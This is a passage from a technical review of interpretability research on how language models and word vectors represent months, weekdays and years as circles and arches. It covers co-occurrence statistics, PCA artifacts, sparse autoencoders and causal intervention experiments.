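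Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis for months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing each entry of the table with the average for its interval accounted for 87% of the variation. The eigenvalues came in rough pairs, 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly wave and 0.88 and 0.76 for the half-yearly one. Perfect symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal. The months matched their predicted positions in these four dimensions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month names. The shuffle is a fair test of the order because it moves whole months and the researchers refitted the rotation each time.

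The half-yearly wave is why months often look like a saddle in three dimensions, a shape researchers compare to a Pringle. The first two components go around the circle once while the third rises and falls twice. The half-yearly wave's variance is about 44% of the yearly wave's in the smaller sample. A saddle is therefore not evidence of a concept beyond the time of year.

The word "may" shows how closely word vectors follow the counts and where language models depart from them. It occurred 19,115 times in the smaller sample, about six times as often as other months, mostly as a verb. When Storan and colleagues kept only the occurrences next to a number or another month, the average cosine rose from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they calculated the principal components for Wikipedia.

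Gemma 2 2B also has a circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues gave it only the name of a month, May was out of place in every layer they showed. The circle from word counts has the same flaw, which supports the idea that Gemma's circle comes from those counts. When the researchers put the name at the end of "The month of the year is", May moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. The model used the context to correct the flaw, which a fixed vector cannot do.

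The match between Wikipedia and Gemma is weaker evidence than it seems that co-occurrence statistics cause the ring. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that extending the mathematics from word embeddings to the activations of language models "rests on an empirical premise". A circle is also a very common shape. A language model could instead learn the order of the months from sentences that state it, and would probably end up with a similar ring. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training language models on text with altered co-occurrences and checking whether the ring changes with them.

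### Arches, ripples and phantom waves

Years do not wrap around as months do, so their co-occurrence table is not circulant. Its eigenvectors are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. Karkada and colleagues derived these eigenvectors for co-occurrence that falls off exponentially and compared them with the vectors for the years 1700 to 2020. The first component rises from one end of the period to the other, and the second is high in the middle and low at both ends (or the reverse). The two form an arch when plotted against each other. Later components oscillate faster and appear as ripples in a three-dimensional plot of the years. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve.

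The Wikipedia vectors fit these predictions well, except for kinks at the two world wars, caused by Wikipedia's heavy coverage of them. Word counts do not explain why years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, were unusually similar in Gemma. That similarity arises because the model processes each digit as a separate token.

Researchers in other fields have known for decades that ordered data produces such arches. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analysed 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives and found the legislators arranged in a horseshoe. It shows that horseshoes arise when the data has a hidden order but only the similarities between nearby items are informative. If all items beyond a certain distance look equally far away, a straight line would put its two ends too far apart, so the line bends. Ecologists have seen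 the same bend when sites differ mainly in altitude, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect.

PCA can also produce wave-shaped components from data that contain no oscillation. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's paper on these "phantom oscillations", which appear when one applies PCA to signals that are smooth or shifted in time. Many different data sets vary slowly in similar ways, so they give similar components. Dyer and Kording warn that this makes it hard to tell what specifically a component means or where it came from.

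The clearest case is a random walk through a space of many dimensions, in which each step is independent of the last. The first principal component of a long walk is half a cosine wave, cos θ, where θ runs from 0 to π over the walk, and it explains about 61% of the variance. The second is a full wave, cos 2θ, and explains about 15%. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component is a function of the first, and plotting them against each other gives a parabola, a smooth arch that looks well organised although the walk has no direction.

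For this reason, the ordered twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 are much weaker evidence for a curved feature than for an ordered one. The arch shows that nearby years have similar vectors, and this similarity is enough to explain both the bend and the ripples, although a model might still use them. A suitable null would be the same PCA applied to a random walk with the same number of points, or to any other sequence in which similarity falls with distance.

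For the months, smoothness alone does not produce a closed ring, because the two ends of the sequence, December and January, must also resemble each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found this resemblance in co-occurrence counts, where January appears with December and February more often than with August. The closed ring is therefore a property of the text, and PCA only makes it visible.

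### Taking out the month pairs

If the circle came only from months that appear near other months, removing those pairs should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the Wikipedia table. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the table and didn't change the text. They set all 144 month–month entries to the value for unrelated words, which made M zero for those entries. They then calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words.

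The months still formed a circle in the right order, although the PCA again excluded May. The dot products between the months were also close to their values before the edit.

The circle survived because many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August. December and January therefore have similar rows in the rest of the table, even if the entry for the pair is zero. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors can capture only the main patterns in the table, and the 144 edited entries out of 625 million hardly affect these. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would disappear. Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, in which the eigenvalues for the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words while the size of the edit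 stays the same.

Karkada and colleagues then repeated the edit on small tables with only the twelve months and a few other words. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, and a hundred gave a very good circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order. But they identified seasonal words by how closely their vectors followed the months around the calendar, so it isn't surprising that these words could restore the order. The full table is better evidence because they did not select its words for seasonality.

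The result also affects how one could test a language model. Even if a model were trained on text in which no two months ever appeared together, it could still form a circle of months from their co-occurrence with seasonal words such as "skiing" and "beach". Finding the circle therefore wouldn't show that the model had inferred the order of the calendar.

### Circles from compression

Prieto and colleagues found a month circle in an even simpler network. They divided a collection of Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of 10,000 common words each block contained. The order of the words and the number of times they occurred were lost. They then trained an autoencoder to compress this list f of ones and zeros to m numbers and rebuild it as

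f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W is the vector for one word. With m = 1,000, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, and so did the raw month columns of the data when the researchers applied PCA to them directly. In a second collection of text taken from the web, the weekdays formed a circle too.

This is superposition. Any overlap between the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon was harmful because they were unrelated, but overlap between related words can be useful. A block that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a "December" vector that partly points towards "Christmas" helps to rebuild the block. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

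Overlapping vectors also need smaller weights. Representing 10,000 words with vectors of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, while the best linear projection onto 1,000 dimensions requires only 1,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours the overlapping arrangement. Clusters of related words were clear at m = 200 and weaker at m = 800, but they became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

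The month circle also faded as the number of dimensions, m, grew. The vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, which leaves no particular order. The Roman numerals from I to X kept their order at larger values of m. In a small artificial version with 12 features in a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when m was below 6, in opposite pairs when m was from 6 to 10, and in 12 perpendicular directions when m was 12.

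This is compatible with the theory for word embeddings, in which the circle appears even with unlimited dimensions as long as nobody edits the co-occurrence table. A word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrences, so a perfect solution contains the circle. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input instead, and in a perfect solution every word is independent of the others, so the same statistics can produce a circle that is only temporary.

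It is hard to say which of the two a large language model resembles more. It has far more features than dimensions, which pushes it to compress them, and it is usually trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues also found a month circle in the output weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But they trained it to list all the words that had appeared so far in the text, which is close to the autoencoder's task, so the result is little evidence about models that predict the next word.

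### What an inherited circle is evidence of

A month circle that also appears in word vectors is real in a fairly strong sense. The months fall in the right order in different texts, and several ways of turning counts into vectors produce the circle, so it isn't an accident or the product of one method.

The month circle is not evidence that a language model calculates with the calendar, because the Wikipedia vectors and the autoencoder also contain it and neither can answer a question about dates. The model may still use the circle, and not every circle comes from word statistics. Prieto and colleagues also found one in a network trained on modular addition, where the inputs were uncorrelated.

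### The word-embedding baseline

These results suggest repeating every analysis of a language model's geometry on plain word vectors. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) did this for several published findings, including other researchers' claim that language models contain maps and timelines. Their evidence was that a linear probe could read a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a historical figure died, from the model's activations on the name.

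Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on averaged word vectors for the same names of nearly 40,000 places and a similar number of people. The table shows the share of the variation (R²) that each probe explained on names left out of its training.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a standard set of word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, token embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
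| Llama 2 7B, best later layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |

About half the variation in location was thus available from word statistics, and Llama's token embeddings, before any processing, did no better than GloVe. The later layers added a great deal, and Barenholtz found that most of it concerned which country a place is in or which century a person died in. Within a country, predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz therefore proposes that researchers report both the size of a model's advantage over word vectors and whether that advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure.

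Word vectors are a weak baseline, because each has to cover all the meanings of a word. Barenholtz also tried vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, so that places with the same name had different vectors. On the names these vectors covered, the R² rose to 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for the year of death, compared with 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because each is already matched to the right place or person and the names come from Wikipedia.

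A structure in a language model may come from word statistics even if word vectors lack it, because the vectors may have been built from the wrong text. Other researchers had found stars and constellations arranged on a sphere in large language models, and Storan and colleagues looked for their positions in word co-occurrence. In the 17 million words of general Wikipedia text, co-occurrence had a correlation of only 0.01 with closeness in the sky. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.45. Storan and colleagues had picked these guides from 24 astronomy books because they passed a test for this correlation at the 5% level. About one book would pass by chance, so the guides probably contain the pattern, but the selection makes it look stronger.

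Word vectors can also show similar patterns despite an important difference between them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The embeddings in every language model they examined vary in waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so do GloVe vectors. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs has the same waves, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

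Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than guessing when they trained it on the same text, although its wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. The wave only shows that the *average* embeddings for the ten digits differ. If the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit also vary a lot, the groups overlap and the probe fails.

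They also changed the training text to find out where each property came from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the transformer's probe score fell to chance. So the waves depended only on the frequencies of the numbers, while the probe's ability to read the digits depended on the contexts in which the numbers appeared. Comparing only the strength of the waves would not have revealed this difference.

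A fair baseline for the weekday circle would apply the same PCA to word vectors for the same seven names, without a fitted map that could create a ring. It should compare the order of the days, how evenly they are spaced, and how much of the variance the circle accounts for. Including the model's token embeddings in the comparison would show how much of the circle is present before the first layer.

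The most informative prompts have a context that conflicts with a name's usual meaning. A word vector for "Monday" is the same in every sentence, and averaging the word vectors in a prompt discards word order. Word vectors therefore can't reproduce the scrambled calendars that David and Fomin described to their models.

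## One multidimensional feature or several correlated single directions

Weekdays can form a ring in calendar order, with more structure than word vectors show, even if the model has no two-dimensional weekday feature. The model might instead have seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, and the ring might appear only because the features for neighbouring days tend to be active together. The plane of the ring would then have no special role.

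### A ring from perpendicular directions

Suppose a model has seven weekday features whose directions d₀ to d₆ have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Each day's name activates its own feature at strength 1 and the features for the days before and after it at strength a. The activation for day k is then

xₖ = dₖ + a(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ₊₁),

where Sunday and Monday count as neighbours.

Some overlap of this kind is realistic. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, has an automatic label for one latent in the GPT-2 SAE that Engels and colleagues used. According to the label, the latent responds to specific days of the week, "particularly Thursday", so it presumably responds less strongly to other days.

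The dot product of two of these activations depends only on the interval between the days, so PCA splits the variance among three circles, as it does for the co-occurrence table. The variance in circle m is proportional to (1 + 2a cos(2πm/7))², for m = 1, 2 and 3. The days are in calendar order only on the circle for m = 1.

| Strength on neighbouring days (a) | Variance in the calendar circle | Variance in the other two circles | Effective dimension |
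|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 56% | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 19% | 2.9 |

No plane stands out without overlap, but with even a little, the first two components show a regular heptagon in calendar order, although all seven directions are perpendicular. This heptagon would score the same as any other on Engels and colleagues' indices of irreducibility. An overlap of 0.2 also gives an effective dimension of 4.8, the value that David and Fomin found for the weekdays in Gemma-31B, though many other arrangements would give the same number.

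Exactly perpendicular decoder vectors can't account for the circle in Mistral, because Engels and colleagues found it by linking decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Single directions can still account for it if each decoder vector is an equal mix of a general "weekday" direction and a direction for one day, with all of these directions perpendicular to one another. Every pair of decoder vectors then has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The ring remains because the "weekday" part is the same for all seven days, so PCA subtracts it with the mean.

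### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned the idea that single directions are the basic units into a mathematical theory. They assume that a model represents a text x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where the a's are fixed directions, the strengths z are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. They also require any 2K of the directions to be clearly linearly independent, so that the strengths can be recovered from f(x).

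This description is provably unique in a fairly strong sense. No other dictionary that fits exactly can use fewer features at a time, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many at a time. The proof assumes that every combination of K features occurs and that their strengths vary freely, which may not hold for correlated weekdays. If "Tuesday" always activates the Monday feature at half strength, the two strengths do not vary freely, and the theorem no longer guarantees that seven separate directions are the only economical description.

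According to a second theorem, an SAE too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones first and keep them as it grows, provided it allows a suitable number of active latents. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from this theorem and test them using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

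The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE recur in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of decoder vectors for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, where a match is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share latents, and between 26% and 59% of their decoder vectors matched. At most 15% of principal components matched, and typically about 1% did.

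Large SAEs should learn both general features and their special cases, but smaller SAEs often lose the general feature. For example, a latent for words beginning with "a" may be replaced by separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". In the Gemini SAEs, the general latent became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest, so their tighter limit on active latents may have caused most of it.

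These results are good evidence against the view that SAE latents are arbitrary, but much weaker evidence about circles. A model with thousands of ordinary single directions and a few dozen circles could pass all three tests, since about 30% of the decoder vectors have no match in every larger SAE. Peng and colleagues also suggest testing the theory on the internal activations of language models, where Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle.

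### A curve of dates from twelve latents

To address circles, Peng and colleagues gave the Gemini model 366 short texts, from "January 1" to "December 31", and picked out twelve month-related latents in the largest SAE. They then ran PCA on the 366-by-12 table of latent strengths, without using the decoder vectors, and obtained a curved structure like the one in the original embeddings. The shape must therefore come from which latents are active together and how strongly. They found the same with eight colour latents and 374 colours.

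They chose the latents, and filtered the colours, through "exploratory inspection". This weakens the claim that a few atomic features account for the shape, because a plot of hand-picked latents doesn't show how much of the variation among dates the other 131,060 latents carry. It matters less for the order of the months, since it would be hard to force all twelve into calendar order just by choosing one clear latent for each.

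The larger difficulty is that an SAE calculates its latents from the model's activations, so a circle in those activations may cause the latents to overlap. Suppose the model stores the weekdays on a flat circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one latent for each day. Each latent projects the activation onto its day's direction, subtracts a threshold of 0.25, and stays at zero if the result is negative. "Tuesday" then activates the Tuesday latent at 0.75, the Monday and Wednesday latents at 0.37, and no others. The neighbouring latents are half as active as the main one, as in the last row of the table above. PCA on these strengths would show a ring with 81% of the variance, just as it would for seven perpendicular features.

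The demonstration therefore shows that curved shapes are compatible with atomic features, as Peng and colleagues say, but it does not show that the features came first.

Taken literally, their assumptions imply that a continuous circle centred on the origin, with nothing else in the activation, can't consist of atomic features. If opposite activations x and −x both had valid descriptions, adding the two would give a set of at most 2K features whose sum, weighted by positive strengths, is zero, which the independence condition rules out. This argument doesn't apply to the GPT-2 weekdays, because they lie on a cone whose circular cross-section is some way from the origin.

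### How many latents a circle takes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds. It describes three ways an SAE could represent such data. In *compact capture*, a small set of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same latents are active at every point on it. In *shattering*, each latent covers one region and is inactive elsewhere. In *dilution*, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping regions.

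They first trained SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and mixed four shapes in each example. The SAEs were best at capturing each shape compactly when they could use about four latents at a time. With many more, the SAEs spread each shape over redundant latents.

Bhalla and colleagues then studied several types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the subspace around it has dimensions. Individual latents were selective for particular weekdays. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives an example for temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat is active at the other.

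Someone who looked only at an SAE's latents could easily take them for separate features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* how an SAE can produce as many of these latents as it has room for. They trained SAEs on points from a circle in two dimensions, and the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, from 4 to 8 to 24 and beyond.

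The gain comes from the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active latents. To exactly rebuild a point halfway between two neighboring latents, an SAE with four evenly spaced latents needs a total strength of 1.41. With eight latents it needs 1.08, and with 24 it needs 1.01.

This could waste much of an SAE's capacity. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a fixed threshold no longer picks out a narrow range of angles. A point at distance 2 and 60 degrees away from a latent's direction has the same projection as a point at distance 1 directly along it. The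 weekdays in GPT-2 vary in strength, so they may resemble this case more than a circle of fixed radius. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of real SAEs.

The number of latents is therefore poor evidence for either description. If the seven weekdays are points on a flat circle, an SAE can reconstruct each exactly with one latent per day, at the lowest possible sparsity penalty, so training does not favor learning two axes instead. The SAE would also learn seven latents if the model had seven perpendicular weekday directions. A small number of latents does not imply a small number of features either, because small SAEs merge related features. Peng and colleagues found a latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which the largest SAE represented with separate latents.

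### Dictionaries made of subspaces

If SAEs break up subspaces because each latent has only one direction, one remedy is to use units with several directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* does this by switching whole groups of decoder vectors on and off together. It penalises the number of dimensions a group uses, but not the number of active vectors in the group.

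The paper also proves that the usual SAE design can need very many latents to represent a continuous feature. If a feature fills d dimensions and the SAE can use only k < d latents for it at a time, the number of latents needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a circle with one active latent at a time, keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. With two active at a time, four latents can represent the circle exactly.

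In Mistral, 12 ordinary latents made the largest contributions to the representation of months, compared with two of the new groups. The average positions of the months within the larger group formed a ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, the new groups had six vectors each. A classifier given one group could tell which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, 86% of the time. A classifier given up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE was right 69% of the time. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the new method's reconstructions made its predictions slightly worse than using reconstructions from an ordinary SAE.

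An SAE made of groups is useful for collecting related information in one place, but it can't show whether months are one feature. It is biased towards finding subspaces, just as an ordinary SAE is biased towards single directions. Six perpendicular features that often occur together would fit quite well into one six-dimensional group. One such group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its space, and few people would call that a single irreducible feature.

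### Why the order needs an explanation

A more basic objection to the view that single directions are all there is is that superposition doesn't explain the order of the days. In the simplest version of superposition, it doesn't matter which features have overlapping directions, so a list of the features and when each is active would describe an activation space completely. Giving those features random, nearly perpendicular directions would then produce an equally good space. But if the weekday circle lies in the directions, the new space would lose it, along with anything the model does with the order.

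Peng and colleagues' demonstration suggests one reply. If the order of the days lies in the features' activity, a list of features that includes their strengths already contains that order, and the ring would survive even if the directions were random, as it does in the example with perpendicular features. This reply works only if neighbouring days overlap in activity, and it leaves open why they overlap. The text may be part of the reason, since, as Goodfire notes, "Monday" occurs more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days.

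Another reply is to add the cosine similarity of every pair of directions to the description. These similarities fix the whole arrangement except for an overall rotation, but they describe the geometry without explaining it. A better explanation would predict which features have similar directions. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, in which overlap between correlated words is useful, provides such an explanation for the months. This is still superposition, but a version in which the arrangement of the directions matters.

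A tree of general and specific features explains why all seven weekdays might have similar directions, since they share a parent, but not why Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

### Where the two descriptions differ

Enough single directions can reproduce any finite set of points if their activity can follow any pattern. The two descriptions therefore differ only when each makes specific predictions beyond those points. For example, perpendicular weekday features and a flat weekday circle make opposite predictions about text that mentions two days.

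Suppose that the activation at the end of a sentence such as "The meeting is on either Monday or Thursday" is the sum of the activations for the two days. If the days are seven separate features, the Monday and Thursday features should be the most active. If the days lie on a flat circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart and nearly cancel, so their sum has a length of 0.45 and points between Tuesday and Wednesday. With the earlier threshold of 0.25, the Tuesday and Wednesday latents would be weakly active at 0.15, and the Monday and Thursday latents would be inactive.

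"Either Tuesday or Wednesday" would give a point in the same direction on the circle, but four times as far from the centre. So a researcher could also skip the SAE and check whether the weekday plane distinguishes the two sentences by anything other than distance. The model might not simply add the two days, so it would be sensible to test first whether it does, using a few pairs of neighbouring days, for which both descriptions predict much the same result.

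Training larger SAEs would be another way to tell the two descriptions apart. Peng and colleagues expect related decoder vectors to become less similar as an SAE grows, because whatever they share gets its own latent. For latents that respond to words beginning with "a" and particular second letters, the median cosine similarity between decoder vectors fell from 0.14 with 32,768 latents to 0.01 with 131,072, although the larger SAE could also use twice as many latents at once. But seven decoder vectors in one plane can't all become perpendicular, and if they are evenly spaced, neighbours keep a cosine similarity of 0.62 however large the SAE is.

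For the 366 dates, the trends could even go in opposite directions. The cosine between separate features should move towards zero, while latents that tile a circle should get closer together. With 24 latents around the circle, neighbours would already have a cosine of 0.97.

It is less clear how to find the relevant latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping nine latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Decoder similarity failed to separate the three concepts, while measures based on which latents are active together worked well. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found the weekday circle using decoder similarity, and a measure of joint activity gave them no interesting groups. Their search would have missed any ring made of perpendicular directions, so the circles they found are not a fair sample of how models represent cyclical concepts.

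Bhalla and colleagues also found that different SAEs agreed closely on the geometry of particular manifolds, but not on individual latents. This agreement supports manifolds as the basic unit less than it seems to, because any SAE that accurately reconstructs the same activations has to preserve their geometry.

Weekdays seem most likely to involve a mixture of one multidimensional feature and several single directions. David and Fomin measured effective dimensions between those of a flat circle and those of seven unrelated directions. A model could well have both a plane in which the days are in order and further directions that identify each day, and different later layers might use different parts.

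## Whether models calculate dates by using the circles

To find out whether later layers use the weekday plane, researchers can change what it contains and see whether the model's answers about dates also change. Engels and colleagues did this with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They used durations of up to a full cycle, which gave 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day had the highest logit of the seven days, or the right month had the highest of the twelve.

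| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing. A circle in calendar order is therefore not enough for calendar arithmetic.

By a count of the published answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays and 17 of its 19 wrong months are exactly one day or month too early. Recalling separately memorised answers would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But rotating too little around the circle, adding slightly inaccurately, or counting the starting day as day one would all produce it.

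### Moving one day to another's place

The intervention changes the activation on the name of the day, such as "Monday", at one layer. Engels and colleagues first fitted the circular probe, which maps the five leading principal components to a point on a circle. They then replaced the activation with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄),

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W projects onto the five components and P is the probe. The pseudo-inverse P⁺ turns a point in the plane back into five components, and c is the new day's place on the circle.

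After this edit, the activation differs from the average only in its position in the plane. Engels and colleagues set everything else to its average because the model might also encode the day in other directions, which later layers could use to restore the original answer. The experiment can therefore show that the plane is sufficient to determine the day, but not that it is necessary.

The researchers tried replacing every starting day with each of the other six, which took 294 interventions. The same test for months took 1,584. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, setting the position on the circle, just two numbers out of 4,096, worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, especially for weekdays. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17 of 32, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

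The circle also usually did better than copying all five components from the other prompt, even though the plane lies within those five. This is probably because copying the five components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest still encoded the original day. The result therefore suggests that the models can also read the day from directions outside the five components, but it doesn't show that the circle is better than the five components. A fairer comparison would average out the rest of the activation in both cases.

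The probe is a possible weak point, since with five components it can map almost any seven points close to a circle. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in the plane they had found by clustering decoder vectors from a Mistral SAE trained on general text. A probe fitted to only two dimensions has much less freedom, and its expected R² for seven random points would be 0.33 instead of 0.83.

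They measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's, so a negative number means the model favoured the new answer. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the usual probe, or odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. When they used the layer 8 probes at layer 6, the usual probe left the two answers about equally likely (0.029), but the SAE plane still gave −2.32. This is good evidence that the plane does not depend on the fitted map.

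### What seven points can show

Moving a day's representation among seven fixed points in the plane shows that later layers read the day from that plane. It doesn't show that they rotate anything, because a model that used a lookup table of 49 answers would respond the same way.

The experiment also doesn't show that calendar order matters. To test this, one could refit the probe with the days in a different order around the circle and repeat the intervention. Seven days can form 360 different rings, so testing them all would take about 106,000 runs of a short prompt. If the calendar ring worked much better than most of the others, later layers would depend on that plane in particular. The model could recover the day from almost any directions that separate the seven names if jumbled rings worked about as well.

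The edits in such a control should all be the same size, because a badly fitting probe can produce very large ones. Rings that differ from the calendar by one swapped pair would use nearly the same plane, so they should work fairly well anyway. The ring that runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday may also work well, because word statistics give it its own plane.

In one experiment, at layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues tested positions other than the seven points for the days. They used 100 angles and distances from the circle's centre ranging from zero to twice its radius, and recorded the model's top answer for several durations. They conclude that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. The result makes it unlikely that the model recognises only the seven exact points.

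However, seven separate directions would produce the same picture. A later layer could score each day by projecting the point onto that day's direction. For a point at distance r and angle θ, day k would get the score r cos(θ − θₖ). The day nearest in angle would get the highest score at any distance, so the plane would divide into seven wedges. A lookup table could then supply the answer for that day. Because the experiment recorded only the top answer, it can't show whether the output changes gradually between two days. *Spokes, not a Ring* later found that the output changes in steps at an early layer.

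### Looking for a rotation

To turn a point at angle a by a further angle b, a model can use the formula

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

along with a similar one for the sine. It has to multiply a coordinate of the day by a coordinate of the duration. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do this, and researchers call the method the "clock" algorithm.

If a language model used a circle to calculate days of the week, we would expect its answers to form a circle on the last token, where the model produces them. Engels and colleagues saw no such circle in the leading components of Mistral's activations there. They then used regression to remove everything that the starting day or the duration could predict on its own. The remaining activations at layer 25 formed a very clear circle, with the answers in calendar order.

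The regression probably didn't create this circle. Each answer occurs once with each starting day and once with each duration, so removing the separate effects of starting day and duration leaves the differences between answers intact. The regression also doesn't favour any particular order of the answers.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the model may use the clock algorithm or a related one called "pizza", but they did not test this. A circle of answers could just as well result from the calculation as be used to perform it. The model has to prepare to output a weekday, and the vectors for weekday names may form a circle because of word statistics.

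### Where the answer appears in Llama 3.1

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B computes the answers to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The durations in the calendar and clock questions went up to two full cycles, such as 24 months.

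Their main tool was distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation, which here involve a starting month, a duration and an answer, and tests it with an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. If the patched part of the activation holds the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

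The right part to copy is often a direction rather than a single entry of the vector. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that tests whether two inputs are both 1. Its two units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs yes if they add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), it outputs no. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) is meant to set the first input to 1, but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still no. If we instead rotate the two units by 20 degrees to recover the inputs, swap the first one, and rotate back, the total is 1.88 and the output is yes. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples without changing the model.

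Feucht and colleagues used it to find subspaces of up to 16 dimensions on the last token. In each layer of the model, attention copies information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The table shows interchange accuracy before and after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Duration, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
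|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

For addition, the first two columns refer to the two numbers being added. After the MLP in layer 18, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, so this MLP seems to combine the starting value with the duration.

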